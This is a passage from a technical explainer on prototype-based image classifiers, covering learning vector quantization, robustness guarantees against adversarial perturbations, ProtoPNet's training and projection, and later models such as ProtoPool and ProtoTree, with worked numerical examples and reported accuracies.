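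w₊ ← w₊ + α f′(μ) · d₋/(d₊ + d₋)² · (x − w₊)

w₋ ← w₋ − α f′(μ) · d₊/(d₊ + d₋)² · (x − w₋)

The pull on the correct prototype is now multiplied by d₋ (13 in the example), and the push on the wrong one by d₊ (5). Each move also scales with the prototype's distance from the case, so A's prototype moves about 1.6 times as far as B's. As long as most cases are closer to their own class's prototype, the pulls outweigh the pushes and the prototypes stay among the data.

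Sato and Yamada chose an S-shaped f that is steepest at μ = 0 and grows steeper there during training. Cases near the boundary therefore have a growing share of the influence on the prototypes. This helps accuracy, but it is another reason not to assume that a learned prototype is typical.

They tested GLVQ on 500 printed Chinese characters in various fonts, with one prototype per character. Using the class means as prototypes gave an error rate of 0.23%. Starting from those means, LVQ2.1 reduced it to 0.11% and GLVQ to 0.05%. With 6,500 test images, that is about 15, 7 and 3 mistakes, so the improvement over the means is clearer than the difference between the two learning methods. The value of μ also helped identify likely errors. Refusing to classify the 0.08% of images with μ above −0.02 removed every error.

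### Learning the distance as well

Plain GLVQ gives every feature the same importance. Relevance LVQ learns a weight for each feature along with the prototypes, so that the distance becomes

d(x, w) = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ)².

Suppose training gives the first measurement in our example a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The case at (2, 6), which went to class B under equal weights, now has a distance of 14.5 to B's prototype and 2.5 to A's, so it goes to A. It matches A's prototype exactly on the first measurement, which now has the most weight.

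*Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) points out that separate weights miss features that matter only in combination. For example, two classes might differ in how heavy people are for their height, even if neither weight nor height alone distinguishes them. Matrix LVQ, from Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, handles this by learning a whole matrix:

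d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ.

This is the same as multiplying every case and prototype by Ω and then taking the ordinary squared distance. If Ω is the single row (1, −1), the distance depends only on the difference between the two measurements. The diagonal entries of Λ show how much each feature counts by itself, and the other entries show how pairs of features count together. If Ω has two rows, one can plot all the cases, prototypes and class boundaries in two dimensions, which is a big advantage when the model has dozens of features.

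The weights can themselves be informative. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann's *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020) gives the example of researchers using them to identify biomarkers of malignancy in adrenal tumours. But a feature's weight also depends on its units and on the other features in the data. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its squared differences 100 times larger, so the same classifier needs a weight 100 times smaller. And if the data contain the same measurement twice, weights of 0.8 and 0 give exactly the same distances as 0.4 and 0.4. A feature with a low weight may therefore still be very informative, if another feature carries the same information.

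### Guarantees against small changes

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Neural networks are often vulnerable to changes that a person would hardly notice. For nearest-prototype classifiers, Saralajew and colleagues proved that one subtraction gives a change size below which no attack can succeed. For a correctly classified case, the guaranteed radius is

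½ (distance to the nearest wrong prototype − distance to the nearest correct prototype),

using distances that are not squared. The proof relies on the triangle inequality. Moving a case by r can increase its distance to the correct prototype by at most r and reduce its distance to a wrong one by at most r, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r.

In the example, the distances from (3, 3) to the two prototypes are √5 and √13, or about 2.236 and 3.606, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.685. This is slightly less than the true distance to the boundary x + y = 7, which is 0.707. The two are equal for a case on the straight line between the prototypes. Voráček and Hein later showed, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), how to compute the exact distance to the boundary efficiently when the classifier uses straight-line distance.

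Saralajew and colleagues tested GLVQ on handwritten digits, allowing an attacker to change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model misclassified 3.66% of the unaltered images. Under the guarantee, no attack of this size could raise the error above 20.58%, and an actual attack raised it to at least 16.39%. A neural network trained with a competing method had a much better bound of 8.05%. The main advantage of the prototype guarantee is speed. One method for neural networks took 15 seconds to certify one small photograph, and GLVQ could certify the whole test set in that time. But GLVQ misclassified 59% of the unaltered photographs.

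The digit model had 128 prototypes for each digit, or 1,280 in total, which is far more than most people would look through. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues had found earlier, in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), that adding prototypes made these models more robust. So the most robust version of a prototype classifier may not be the easiest to understand.

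Prototypes alone also don't make a model robust. The 2020 paper tested an LVQ variant that turns distances into probabilities, using the same kind of formula as Snell and colleagues, and trains on those probabilities. The variant misclassified 1.70% of unaltered digits, fewer than GLVQ, but the attack raised its error to 100%. GLVQ's cost function rewards a large gap between the two distances, and the variant's does not do so in a way that yields a robustness guarantee.

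Matrix LVQ did badly in the 2019 tests, possibly because the theory's guarantee applies to the learned distance. If a feature has a weight of 100, changing it by 0.1 moves the case by a full unit of learned distance. An attack can therefore be tiny in the original units and still exceed the guaranteed radius.

More recent work replaces the nearest-prototype rule with a richer one. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, use prototypes that don't belong to any one class, and let the absence of a prototype count as evidence. The score for a class is

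Σₖ bₖ [rₖsₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − sₖ)],

where sₖ is how strongly the input matches prototype k, rₖ is how far the class requires that match, and the weights bₖ add up to one. Suppose a class has two equally weighted prototypes and requires the first to be present and the second to be absent. An input that matches them at 0.9 and 0.2 scores ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.85.

The study compared this model with GLVQ on handwritten digits, using 20 prototypes in total. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under a strong attack that could change an image by a distance of up to 1, and the accuracy the theory guarantees against any attack within that distance.

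| Model | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| New model | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| New model, trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

The new model does better than GLVQ on everything except the guarantee. Its guarantee is low mostly because the proof applies the triangle inequality several times and loses some precision each time. There may be no successful attack even where the proof fails to rule one out.

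### Prototypes in a latent space

All these models work best when distance between raw inputs is meaningful. Kohonen and colleagues warned in 1992 that pixels and sound samples usually need careful preprocessing. Li and colleagues' digit network learns this preprocessing together with the prototypes.

The network's backbone is the encoder of an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a latent vector. The autoencoder's decoder is trained to rebuild the image from that vector. The prototype layer comes after the encoder and holds the 15 prototypes. These are also latent vectors, so the decoder can turn each one into a picture.

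Training minimises a sum of four terms. One penalises wrong predictions and another penalises poor reconstructions. The other two keep the prototypes close to the data. With m prototypes pⱼ, n training cases xᵢ and an encoder f, they are

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖².

R₁ is small when every prototype has a training case nearby. R₂ is small when every training case has a prototype nearby, and is the quantity k-means minimises.

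The two terms can conflict. The four class-A cases used earlier, at (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0), show this if we treat them as latent vectors with a single prototype. With the prototype at their mean, (2, 1), R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 2.5. Moving it to the real case at (2, 2) lowers R₁ to 0 but raises R₂ to 3.5. If both terms count equally, the best position is halfway between these two points, at (2, 1.5), where there is no case. In a real network, the encoder can also move the cases closer together, so both terms can become small, but a prototype still does not have to coincide with a training case.

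Li and colleagues tested the two terms on the task of identifying which of 11 angles a car was seen from in computer-generated pictures. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes didn't look like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled each other, and the set didn't cover the full range of cars. The evidence is a set of pictures, with no numerical measure of realism, but the differences Li and colleagues describe are what we would expect from the formulas.

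The prototype network was about as accurate as ordinary networks on these simple data sets. On the digits, it scored 99.22%, and a version with only the prototype layer replaced by an ordinary one scored 99.24%. On the cars, the scores were 93.5% with prototypes and 94.2% without, a difference of one picture out of 154. On small greyscale images of clothing, the prototype network scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

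The prototype pictures make the explanations look easier to read than they are. The final layer multiplies distances by weights, and the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the digit 0. An image's score for 0 therefore drops a lot if the image is far from this prototype, and only a little if it is close. In effect, the network works largely by elimination, and the correct digit ends up with the highest score because the other scores drop more. One prototype looks like a 2 but has stronger negative weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues note that it would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined. That's plausible, but someone who saw only the picture would misunderstand what the prototype does.

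### The trouble with decoders

The decoded prototypes also lose detail. The cars all had the same average colour, and the clothes lacked stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned which details matter for the task. This explanation makes sense for the cars, since colour doesn't help to identify the viewing angle, but it is less convincing for the clothes, where a collar could help to distinguish a shirt from a pullover.

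Another possible explanation is that the decoder was trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurry images. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the images that share a latent vector and white (1) in the other half. Drawing it as black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while drawing it as grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so the decoder minimises its error by drawing the pixel grey, even though it is grey in none of the images.

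Centred digits on a plain background have little detail for the decoder to blur. On natural photographs, Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes. This is probably in large part because photographs of birds, for example, vary in pose, lighting and background, and a short latent vector can't record all of it. ProtoPNet drops the decoder and uses projection, which replaces each prototype with the latent vector of a real image patch.

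A model can also avoid a decoder by storing each prototype as an image and passing it through the encoder whenever its latent vector is needed. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, do this with GLVQ. They start with one random training image per class and adjust its pixels during training. Each prototype can therefore always be shown as a picture, but the picture may still be misleading. If the encoder is very sensitive, small changes to the pixels could move the latent vector a long way while the image looks almost the same.

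The same sensitivity undermines the robustness guarantee. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) predicted that prototype layers would make deep networks harder to attack. But the guaranteed radius is measured in the latent space, and an unrestricted encoder can turn a tiny change in the input into a large latent one. Khan and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the encoder stretches distances by at most a known factor L. The radius in the input space is then the latent radius divided by L. With a latent radius of 0.685 and L = 5, an attacker would have to change the input by at least 0.137. Shrinking the whole latent space to lower L doesn't help, because the latent radius shrinks with it.

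Khan and colleagues try to limit the stretching by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the encoder when the latent vector moves too far. When an attacker could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.2, their prototype model kept about 53% accuracy, while every model without the penalty fell to almost zero. The gains on photographs were smaller and less consistent, and the models still failed under changes too slight to alter a person's judgement. Even with the penalty, the encoder exceeded the stretching limit at the end of training on 25% of the sampled pairs for digits and 95% for one set of photographs, so robustness to the attacks tested doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

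## How does ProtoPNet classify an image?

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The training labels give only the species, so names such as "head prototype" come from people who looked at the prototypes afterwards.

### From a photograph to similarity scores

The program resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and feeds it to the backbone. The backbone consists of a standard image network, such as VGG19 or ResNet34, that has already been trained to classify everyday photographs, and two small extra layers. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors, each corresponding roughly to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the photograph. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and the last layer converts each number to a value between 0 and 1.

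A prototype is a single vector of the same length. With ten prototypes for each species, the network has 2,000. It measures the squared distance d² from every prototype to each of the 49 latent vectors, which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph, and turns each into a similarity score:

similarity = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If we ignore it, the formula simplifies to ln(1 + 1/d²). Squared distances of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 then give scores of 0.69, 2.40, 4.62 and 6.91. One match at a squared distance of 0.001 therefore scores about as much as ten matches at 1 combined.

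To convert a score s back into a distance, we can use d² = 1/(eˢ − 1). The woodpecker's head scored 6.499, which means a squared distance of about 0.0015 and a distance of 0.039. Its wing scored 4.392, which means a distance of 0.112. So the wing is almost three times as far from its prototype as the head is, which is hard to guess from the scores. (An ε of 0.0001 would change the head's distance only slightly, to 0.038, and would cap all scores at 9.21.)

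If the vectors have 128 numbers, a distance of 0.039 means corresponding numbers typically differ by about 0.003. How close that is depends on the backbone. If the backbone puts all bird heads within 0.1 of each other, 0.039 is less impressive.

The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map. The network keeps only the highest, so a second good match for the same prototype adds nothing. For the head prototype, the score at the best-matching position is 6.499. The later steps don't use the position, so a head at the top of the picture counts as much as one at the bottom. This is useful because birds pose in many ways, but it also means that a head and a wing count just as much when they are in an implausible arrangement or belong to different birds.

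### The scoring sheet

The scoring layer multiplies the similarity scores by a set of weights for each species and adds up the results. Chen and colleagues print part of this calculation for two similar species, the red-bellied woodpecker and the red-cockaded woodpecker. The "all others" rows below are the totals minus the printed points.

| Species | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
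| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | Third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | All others | | | 15.807 |
| | **Total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | Second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | Third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | All others | | | 9.924 |
| | **Total** | | | **16.886** |

The three printed prototypes account for 52% of the points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 41% of those for the red-cockaded. They give a fair impression of why the network scored the red-bellied woodpecker higher, but they aren't enough to check the totals.

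The network turns the totals into probabilities with the same kind of formula that Snell and colleagues apply to distances, so only the differences between totals matter. The gap of 15.85 makes the red-bellied woodpecker e^15.85, or about 7.6 million, times as probable as the red-cockaded. This figure can't be taken literally, because single ProtoPNets misclassified about a fifth or more of the test photographs.

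A complete explanation is much longer than the printed one. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) count ten similarity scores and ten weights for a species' own prototypes, or 20 numbers in all. But each species also has a weight for every prototype of the other 199 species, and including these weights and the matching similarity scores raises the count to 4,000. Most of the 1,990 extra weights for each species are close to zero after training, but their effects can add up. If they averaged −0.001 and every similarity score were 1, they would lower the species' total by about 2 points.

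### Training the backbone and the prototypes

Training has three stages. The first uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each adjustable number a little in the direction that reduces a total penalty. It adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the scoring layer stays fixed. The total penalty is

cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep.

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for classification, and it is large when the network gives the correct species a low probability. The other two terms shape the latent space. For n training photographs, with z standing for a latent vector of photograph i and p for a prototype, they are

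Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over p of the same species, min over z, of ‖z − p‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over p of other species, min over z, of ‖z − p‖².

The cluster term, Clst, is small when every photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is lowest when every patch is far from the prototypes of other species.

Suppose a photograph's smallest squared distance to a prototype of its own species is 0.05, and its smallest to any other prototype is 0.40. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), which reused the original training settings, lists a weight of 0.8 for the cluster term and 0.08 for the separation term. (It writes the latter as −0.08, presumably because it leaves the minus sign out of the term.) The photograph then contributes 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.008 to the penalty before averaging. Reducing the squared distance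 to the nearest prototype of its own species lowers the penalty ten times as much as increasing the squared distance to the nearest other prototype by the same amount.

The cluster term resembles R₂ in Li and colleagues' digit network, but ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R₁, the term that kept every prototype near a real case. If a prototype is never the closest one to any photograph of its species, the cluster term doesn't pull it towards the data, but the cross-entropy term still does, because a better match on photographs of that species adds points to that species' total.

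The separation term favours parts that distinguish a species over parts that are typical of it. If two sparrow species have the same plain brown wing, a prototype of that wing will be close to photographs of both, which raises the penalty. As with learning vector quantization, a prototype may therefore not show what most members of its class look like.

During this stage, each species has a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for everyone else's. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative weights force the network to learn a meaningful latent space, because a patch that resembles another species' prototype then lowers the total for the correct species. A little algebra suggests that the negative weights matter less than this. Let S be the sum of a species' own ten similarity scores, and T the sum of all 2,000. The species' total is

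S − 0.5(T − S) = 1.5S − 0.5T.

Since T is the same for all species, it has no effect on the probabilities. The network would behave identically if the weights were 1.5 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others. The species would compete for probability even without negative weights, and this competition is the main thing that discourages a match with the wrong species.

After five warm-up passes through the data, the 2021 study trained the entire network for only six more. The learning rate was 0.003 for the prototypes and 0.0001 for the backbone, so the prototypes could change much faster. This makes sense because the backbone starts with features already learned from images, while the prototypes start from random values.

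### Projection onto real patches

Projection, the second stage, replaces each prototype with the closest latent vector from any training photograph of its species:

p ← the z that minimises ‖z − p‖, over all patches of all training photographs of that species.

CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and each photograph has 49 patches, so a prototype has about 1,470 candidate patches to move to. Once it has moved to one, the program can show the photograph that the patch came from.

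The prototype matches its patch exactly only as long as the backbone stays the same. If gradient descent resumes, the patch's latent vector will change, and the prototype will also move. The stages can be repeated several times, but any further change to the backbone or the prototypes requires another projection.

Several prototypes can end up on the same patch, so 2,000 is an upper limit on the number of distinct prototypes. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) estimates how many remain distinct, using the most accurate tenth of the networks in its experiments. For ProtoPNet with its original distance measure, on cropped CUB photographs, 48% to 76% of the prototypes were distinct, depending on the backbone. A network that starts with 2,000 would therefore end with roughly 960 to 1,510. Having fewer distinct prototypes makes the network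 quicker to look through, but some parts count more than once, because two identical prototypes always have the same similarity score and both add points.

To see what each prototype represented, Chen and colleagues looked for the patches closest to it. One prototype's closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, another's were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and a third's were the feet of a gull. They report that the closest patches generally show the same part and mostly come from the same species. They support this with examples, and explicitly chose not to quantify how interpretable the individual prototypes are.

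Some prototypes represent the background, because the labels give only the species, and water or branches can help to identify a bird that usually appears near them. The closest patches to a background prototype tend to come from many species, so a program can find and remove these prototypes automatically. However, this test could miss a background that appears with only one species, which is the kind most likely to mislead the classifier.

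### Fitting the scoring layer

The third stage keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights in the scoring layer. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w|,

where the sum runs over every weight that connects a species to another species' prototype. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck.

Chen and colleagues added the penalty to push these weights towards zero, because they wanted the network to rely less on elimination, as in "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay". Li and colleagues' digit network relies largely on elimination. Penalising the absolute value of a weight is more effective here than penalising its square, because a squared penalty puts little pressure on weights that are already small.

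The 2021 study sets λ to only 0.0001, but the penalty can still be large because it applies to 398,000 such weights, 1,990 for each of 200 species. When all of them are at −0.5, the penalty is 19.9, whereas the cross-entropy of a network that guesses at random among the 200 species is only 5.3. These weights are also of little use to the network. Moving all of them from −0.5 to 0 doesn't change which species has the highest total, because the T term is the same for every species.

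The weights may still be negative after this stage, because the original method does not constrain them to be positive. A resemblance to one species can therefore lower the score for another, though the effect is usually small. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype models, incorrectly describes ProtoPNet's weights as constrained to be positive.

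### How the program draws the box

Many image classifiers at the time could highlight the parts of a photograph they relied on. ProtoPNet also shows the training patches that match those parts, so the program has to compute where to crop each patch from its training image.

The program enlarges the activation map to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolating between its 49 values. It then finds the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only 5% of pixels reach or exceed. The displayed patch is the smallest rectangle that contains all of those pixels. To show a prototype, the program applies the same procedure to the training photograph that the prototype came from.

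The size of the box therefore depends partly on the choice of 5%. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the box must contain at least 2,509 of them. That is the area of about two and a half grid squares, although the prototype is the latent vector of only one. If the pixels with the highest values form a round spot, the box is about 57 pixels wide. If they form two spots in opposite corners, the box covers nearly the whole photograph, including the area in between where the match is poor.

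Every activation map has a top 5%, so the program can draw a box even when nothing in the photograph matches well. The best red-cockaded prototype scored 2.452 on the red-bellied woodpecker, which means a distance of 0.31, about eight times the distance for the red-bellied head. The program still draws a box for it, and only the score shows how weak the match is. The box may also leave out parts of the photograph that affected the score, because in most of the backbones each latent vector can depend on the entire photograph.

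### What the projection theorem guarantees

Replacing a prototype with a real case can change a prediction, as it did in the two-dimensional example. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this effect for images that the network classified correctly before projection. For some number δ between 0 and 1, it makes these assumptions:

- The patch of the image closest to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
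- Each prototype of the correct species starts at most √(1−δ) from its closest patch and moves by at most √(1+δ) − 1 times that distance.
- Each prototype of another species moves by at most θ times its distance to its closest patch, minus √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m, with a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and 0 for all others.

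Under these assumptions, the correct species' total falls by at most

Δ = m ln[(1+δ)(2−δ)],

and no other species' total rises by more than Δ. If the top two totals are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

With ten prototypes per species, the top two species must be about 14 to 16 points apart, because (1+δ)(2−δ) is always between 2 and 2.25, which puts Δ between 6.9 and 8.1. The two woodpeckers were 15.85 points apart, so the theorem might not cover even that very confident prediction. This comparison is rough, because the printed totals were computed after projection, with fitted weights, and a third species may have come second. The theorem gives no guarantee for closer decisions, which projection is most likely to change.

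The required gap is twice as large as necessary. Multiplying a squared distance by some factor changes the similarity score by at most the logarithm of that factor. The assumptions let the squared distance grow by a factor of at most 1+δ for the correct species and shrink by a factor of at most 2−δ for the others. So the correct species' total loses at most 10 ln(1+δ), another species' total gains at most 10 ln(2−δ), and the gap between them shrinks by at most Δ, not 2Δ. A lead of 6.9 to 8.1 points is therefore enough, and the woodpecker would easily exceed it.

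The limits on movement are harder to relax. The loosest limit, at δ ≈ 0.44, lets a prototype move by about 20% of its distance to the closest patch in the image, compared with 5% at δ = 0.1. If the head prototype was 0.039 from the woodpecker's head before projection, it could move by at most 0.008 even under the loosest limit. A closer match leaves less room to move, although moving a prototype towards the image's own patch would only strengthen a correct prediction. Many predictions will stay the same even when these conditions aren't met, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

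Chen and colleagues argue that the cluster term keeps the movements short. That is plausible for prototypes that are often the closest to a photograph, but the term doesn't act on the rest. The assumption about weights is less of a problem. At the first projection the cross-species weights are −0.5, not 0, but as shown above, this only makes every gap 1.5 times as large, and the required lead grows by the same factor.

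In practice, measuring accuracy before and after projection is more informative. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, warn that projection can reduce accuracy early in training, though the effect settles down later. Their training procedure tracks accuracy just before and at each projection, and stops only when neither measure has improved for several projections. Carmichael and colleagues also note that several later models skip projection, usually on the grounds that this improves accuracy. Skipping it could only improve accuracy if projection changes some predictions.

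### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues (2019) compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and the same training photographs, all cropped to the bird. The table shows the average accuracy over three training runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
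| ResNet152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate with the two VGG backbones and less accurate with the other four. The standard deviations between runs were at most 0.4 points, so most of the differences are too large to be chance variation in training. On average, ProtoPNet was about 0.8 points less accurate. This loss is modest, but it is larger than on handwritten digits, where Li and colleagues found almost none.

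Adding the species totals from three ProtoPNets, with VGG19, ResNet34 and DenseNet121 as backbones, raised accuracy to 84.8%, from 80.2% for the best of the three alone. The combined model still adds up scores from prototypes, but it uses 30 per species instead of ten, or up to 6,000 in total. Chen and colleagues describe its accuracy as on a par with some of the best models of the time, such as one with 85.1% on cropped photographs. Those were mostly single networks, though, and combining three ordinary networks would probably have improved their accuracy too.

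The cropping matters too, because it relies on a person drawing a box around each bird, even in the test photographs. On full photographs, ProtoPNets with VGG19, DenseNet121 and DenseNet161 were 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accurate, 4 to 6 points lower than on cropped ones. Together they reached 80.8%, while the best full-photograph model in the comparison reached 86.5%. Willard and colleagues also used full photographs, and found that the original ProtoPNet ranged from 2.4 points better than an ordinary network to 4.6 points worse, depending on the backbone.

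Chen and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet on a data set of 196 car models. The accuracy of single ProtoPNets was within 3 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. A combination of three reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% to 92.8% for the leading models they cite.

The published accuracies may be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that the original code had no validation set, a separate group of photographs for making decisions during training. Instead, it measured accuracy on the test photographs after each round and used the result to decide which versions of the network to save. This favours versions that score well on the test photographs by chance. When they ran the original code, they came close to the published figures but could not reproduce them.

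Willard and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this kind of selection can matter. For each of six backbones, they trained many versions of a tuned ProtoPNet and reported results for the version that did best on the test set and the version they would have chosen using a validation set. The version that did best on the test set scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher. A gain of that size could account for ProtoPNet's 1.5-point lead with VGG16, unless the ordinary networks benefited equally from selection.

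## What did later image models change, and how do they compare?

Most successors to ProtoPNet keep its basic calculation and try to fix particular defects. ProtoPNet has too many prototypes to look through, every prototype covers a square of the same size, and it is often unclear what a prototype stands for.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

Because each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one species, two species of sparrow may each have a prototype for much the same eye. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merge such prototypes after training. Latent distance is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because the separation term pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same thing. ProtoPShare instead compares the similarity scores that two prototypes, p and q, get on every training photograph x:

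similarity of p and q = 1 / Σₓ (score of p on x − score of q on x)²

Suppose prototype p scores 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on three photographs, and prototype q scores 3.8, 1.1 and 0.5. The squared differences add to 0.05, and the similarity is the inverse of that sum, 20. A prototype that scores 1.0, 4.0 and 0.5 has a similarity to p of 0.06. Because p and q are so similar, the program removes p, lets its species use q, and adds p's weights to q's. It merges a small percentage of the prototypes at a time and readjusts the scoring layer after each round. In one network, this combined 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

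Merging prototypes lowers accuracy. With a ResNet34 backbone, merging 2,000 prototypes into 400 gave an accuracy of 74.7%, about 5 points below ProtoPNet. But a ProtoPNet that started with only 400 prototypes reached 72.6%, so it is better to start with many and merge them. Merging prototypes at random also worked surprisingly well until about half were gone, which suggests that many of the 2,000 were unnecessary.

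The same group's next model, ProtoPool, learns what to share during training. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, give the network a pool of 202 prototypes, and give each species ten slots to fill from the pool. Each slot has a probability for every prototype, and these start out equal, at about 0.005. The network computes them with the Gumbel-softmax formula,

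yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ),

where qᵢ is a learned preference for prototype i, ηᵢ is random noise and τ is a "temperature". The noise makes the network try different prototypes, and a low temperature makes the choice almost all-or-nothing. If we ignore the noise, two prototypes with preferences of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% at τ = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at τ = 0.1. A further penalty discourages a species from filling two slots with the same prototype. With 2,000 slots and 202 prototypes, each prototype serves about ten species on average.

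ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to steer prototypes away from the background. It takes the highest value in the activation map, as ProtoPNet does, and subtracts the map's average. In one example, a prototype for a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype for plain sky matches almost everywhere, so it might have a maximum of 6 and an average of 5, and would score only 1.

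The table shows the accuracy on CUB that Rymarczyk and colleagues reported in 2021. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs, and ImageNet is a more general one.

| Backbone | Model | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, trained on ImageNet | ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% |
| | ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| | ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% |
| | TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| ResNet50, trained on iNaturalist | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2% |
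| | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% |

With the ResNet34 backbone, TesNet is 2.4 points more accurate than ProtoPool on CUB, although the paper describes ProtoPool as the most accurate model. TesNet builds its latent space from a set of basis concepts and keeps ten prototypes per species. ProtoPool gains 5.2 points from a deeper backbone pretrained on images of many animals, which is more than the difference between most of the prototype methods.

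### A path of yes-or-no tests

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the scoring layer with a decision tree. Their model, ProtoTree, has one prototype at each fork. The network finds the patch of the image closest to that prototype and computes

probability of going right = exp(−distance),

where going right means that the prototype is present. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 90%, and a distance of 0.69 gives 50%.

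During training, every photograph goes down all the branches at once, in proportion to these probabilities. Each endpoint, or leaf, has its own probabilities for the 200 species, and the prediction is the weighted average across all the leaves. One leaf identifies scarlet tanagers by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. If the network gives these findings probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the leaf's weight is their product, 0.648.

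After training, the program can follow only the path to the most probable leaf. This gave the same prediction as the full calculation for 99.9% of test photographs, using an average of 8.3 tests per photograph and never more than nine. Nauta and colleagues also removed branches whose leaves barely distinguished between species, which reduced the number of prototypes from 511 to about 202 and hardly changed accuracy. Projection also hardly changed accuracy, because the learned prototypes were on average only 0.002 from the nearest training patch.

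A short path through the tree is easy to follow, but it can rely heavily on absent features. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a bird that the tree labels a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is also true of many other species. Nauta and colleagues see this as an advantage, since using absence reduces the number of prototypes and resembles the way people narrow down the options in the game "Guess Who?". Absent features can be enough to separate the species that remain at that point in the tree, but a reader may learn little about what a sparrow looks like. Prototypes near the top of the tree were also harder to interpret, probably because a single patch there has to split a large and varied group of species in two.

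ProtoTree reaches 82.2% accuracy on CUB, 3 points above ProtoPNet in the paper's comparison, but ProtoTree's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist. On the 196 car models, where both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree scored 86.6% and ProtoPNet 86.1%. The tree probably contributes little to accuracy, and its main benefit is the shorter explanation.

### Prototypes with flexible shapes

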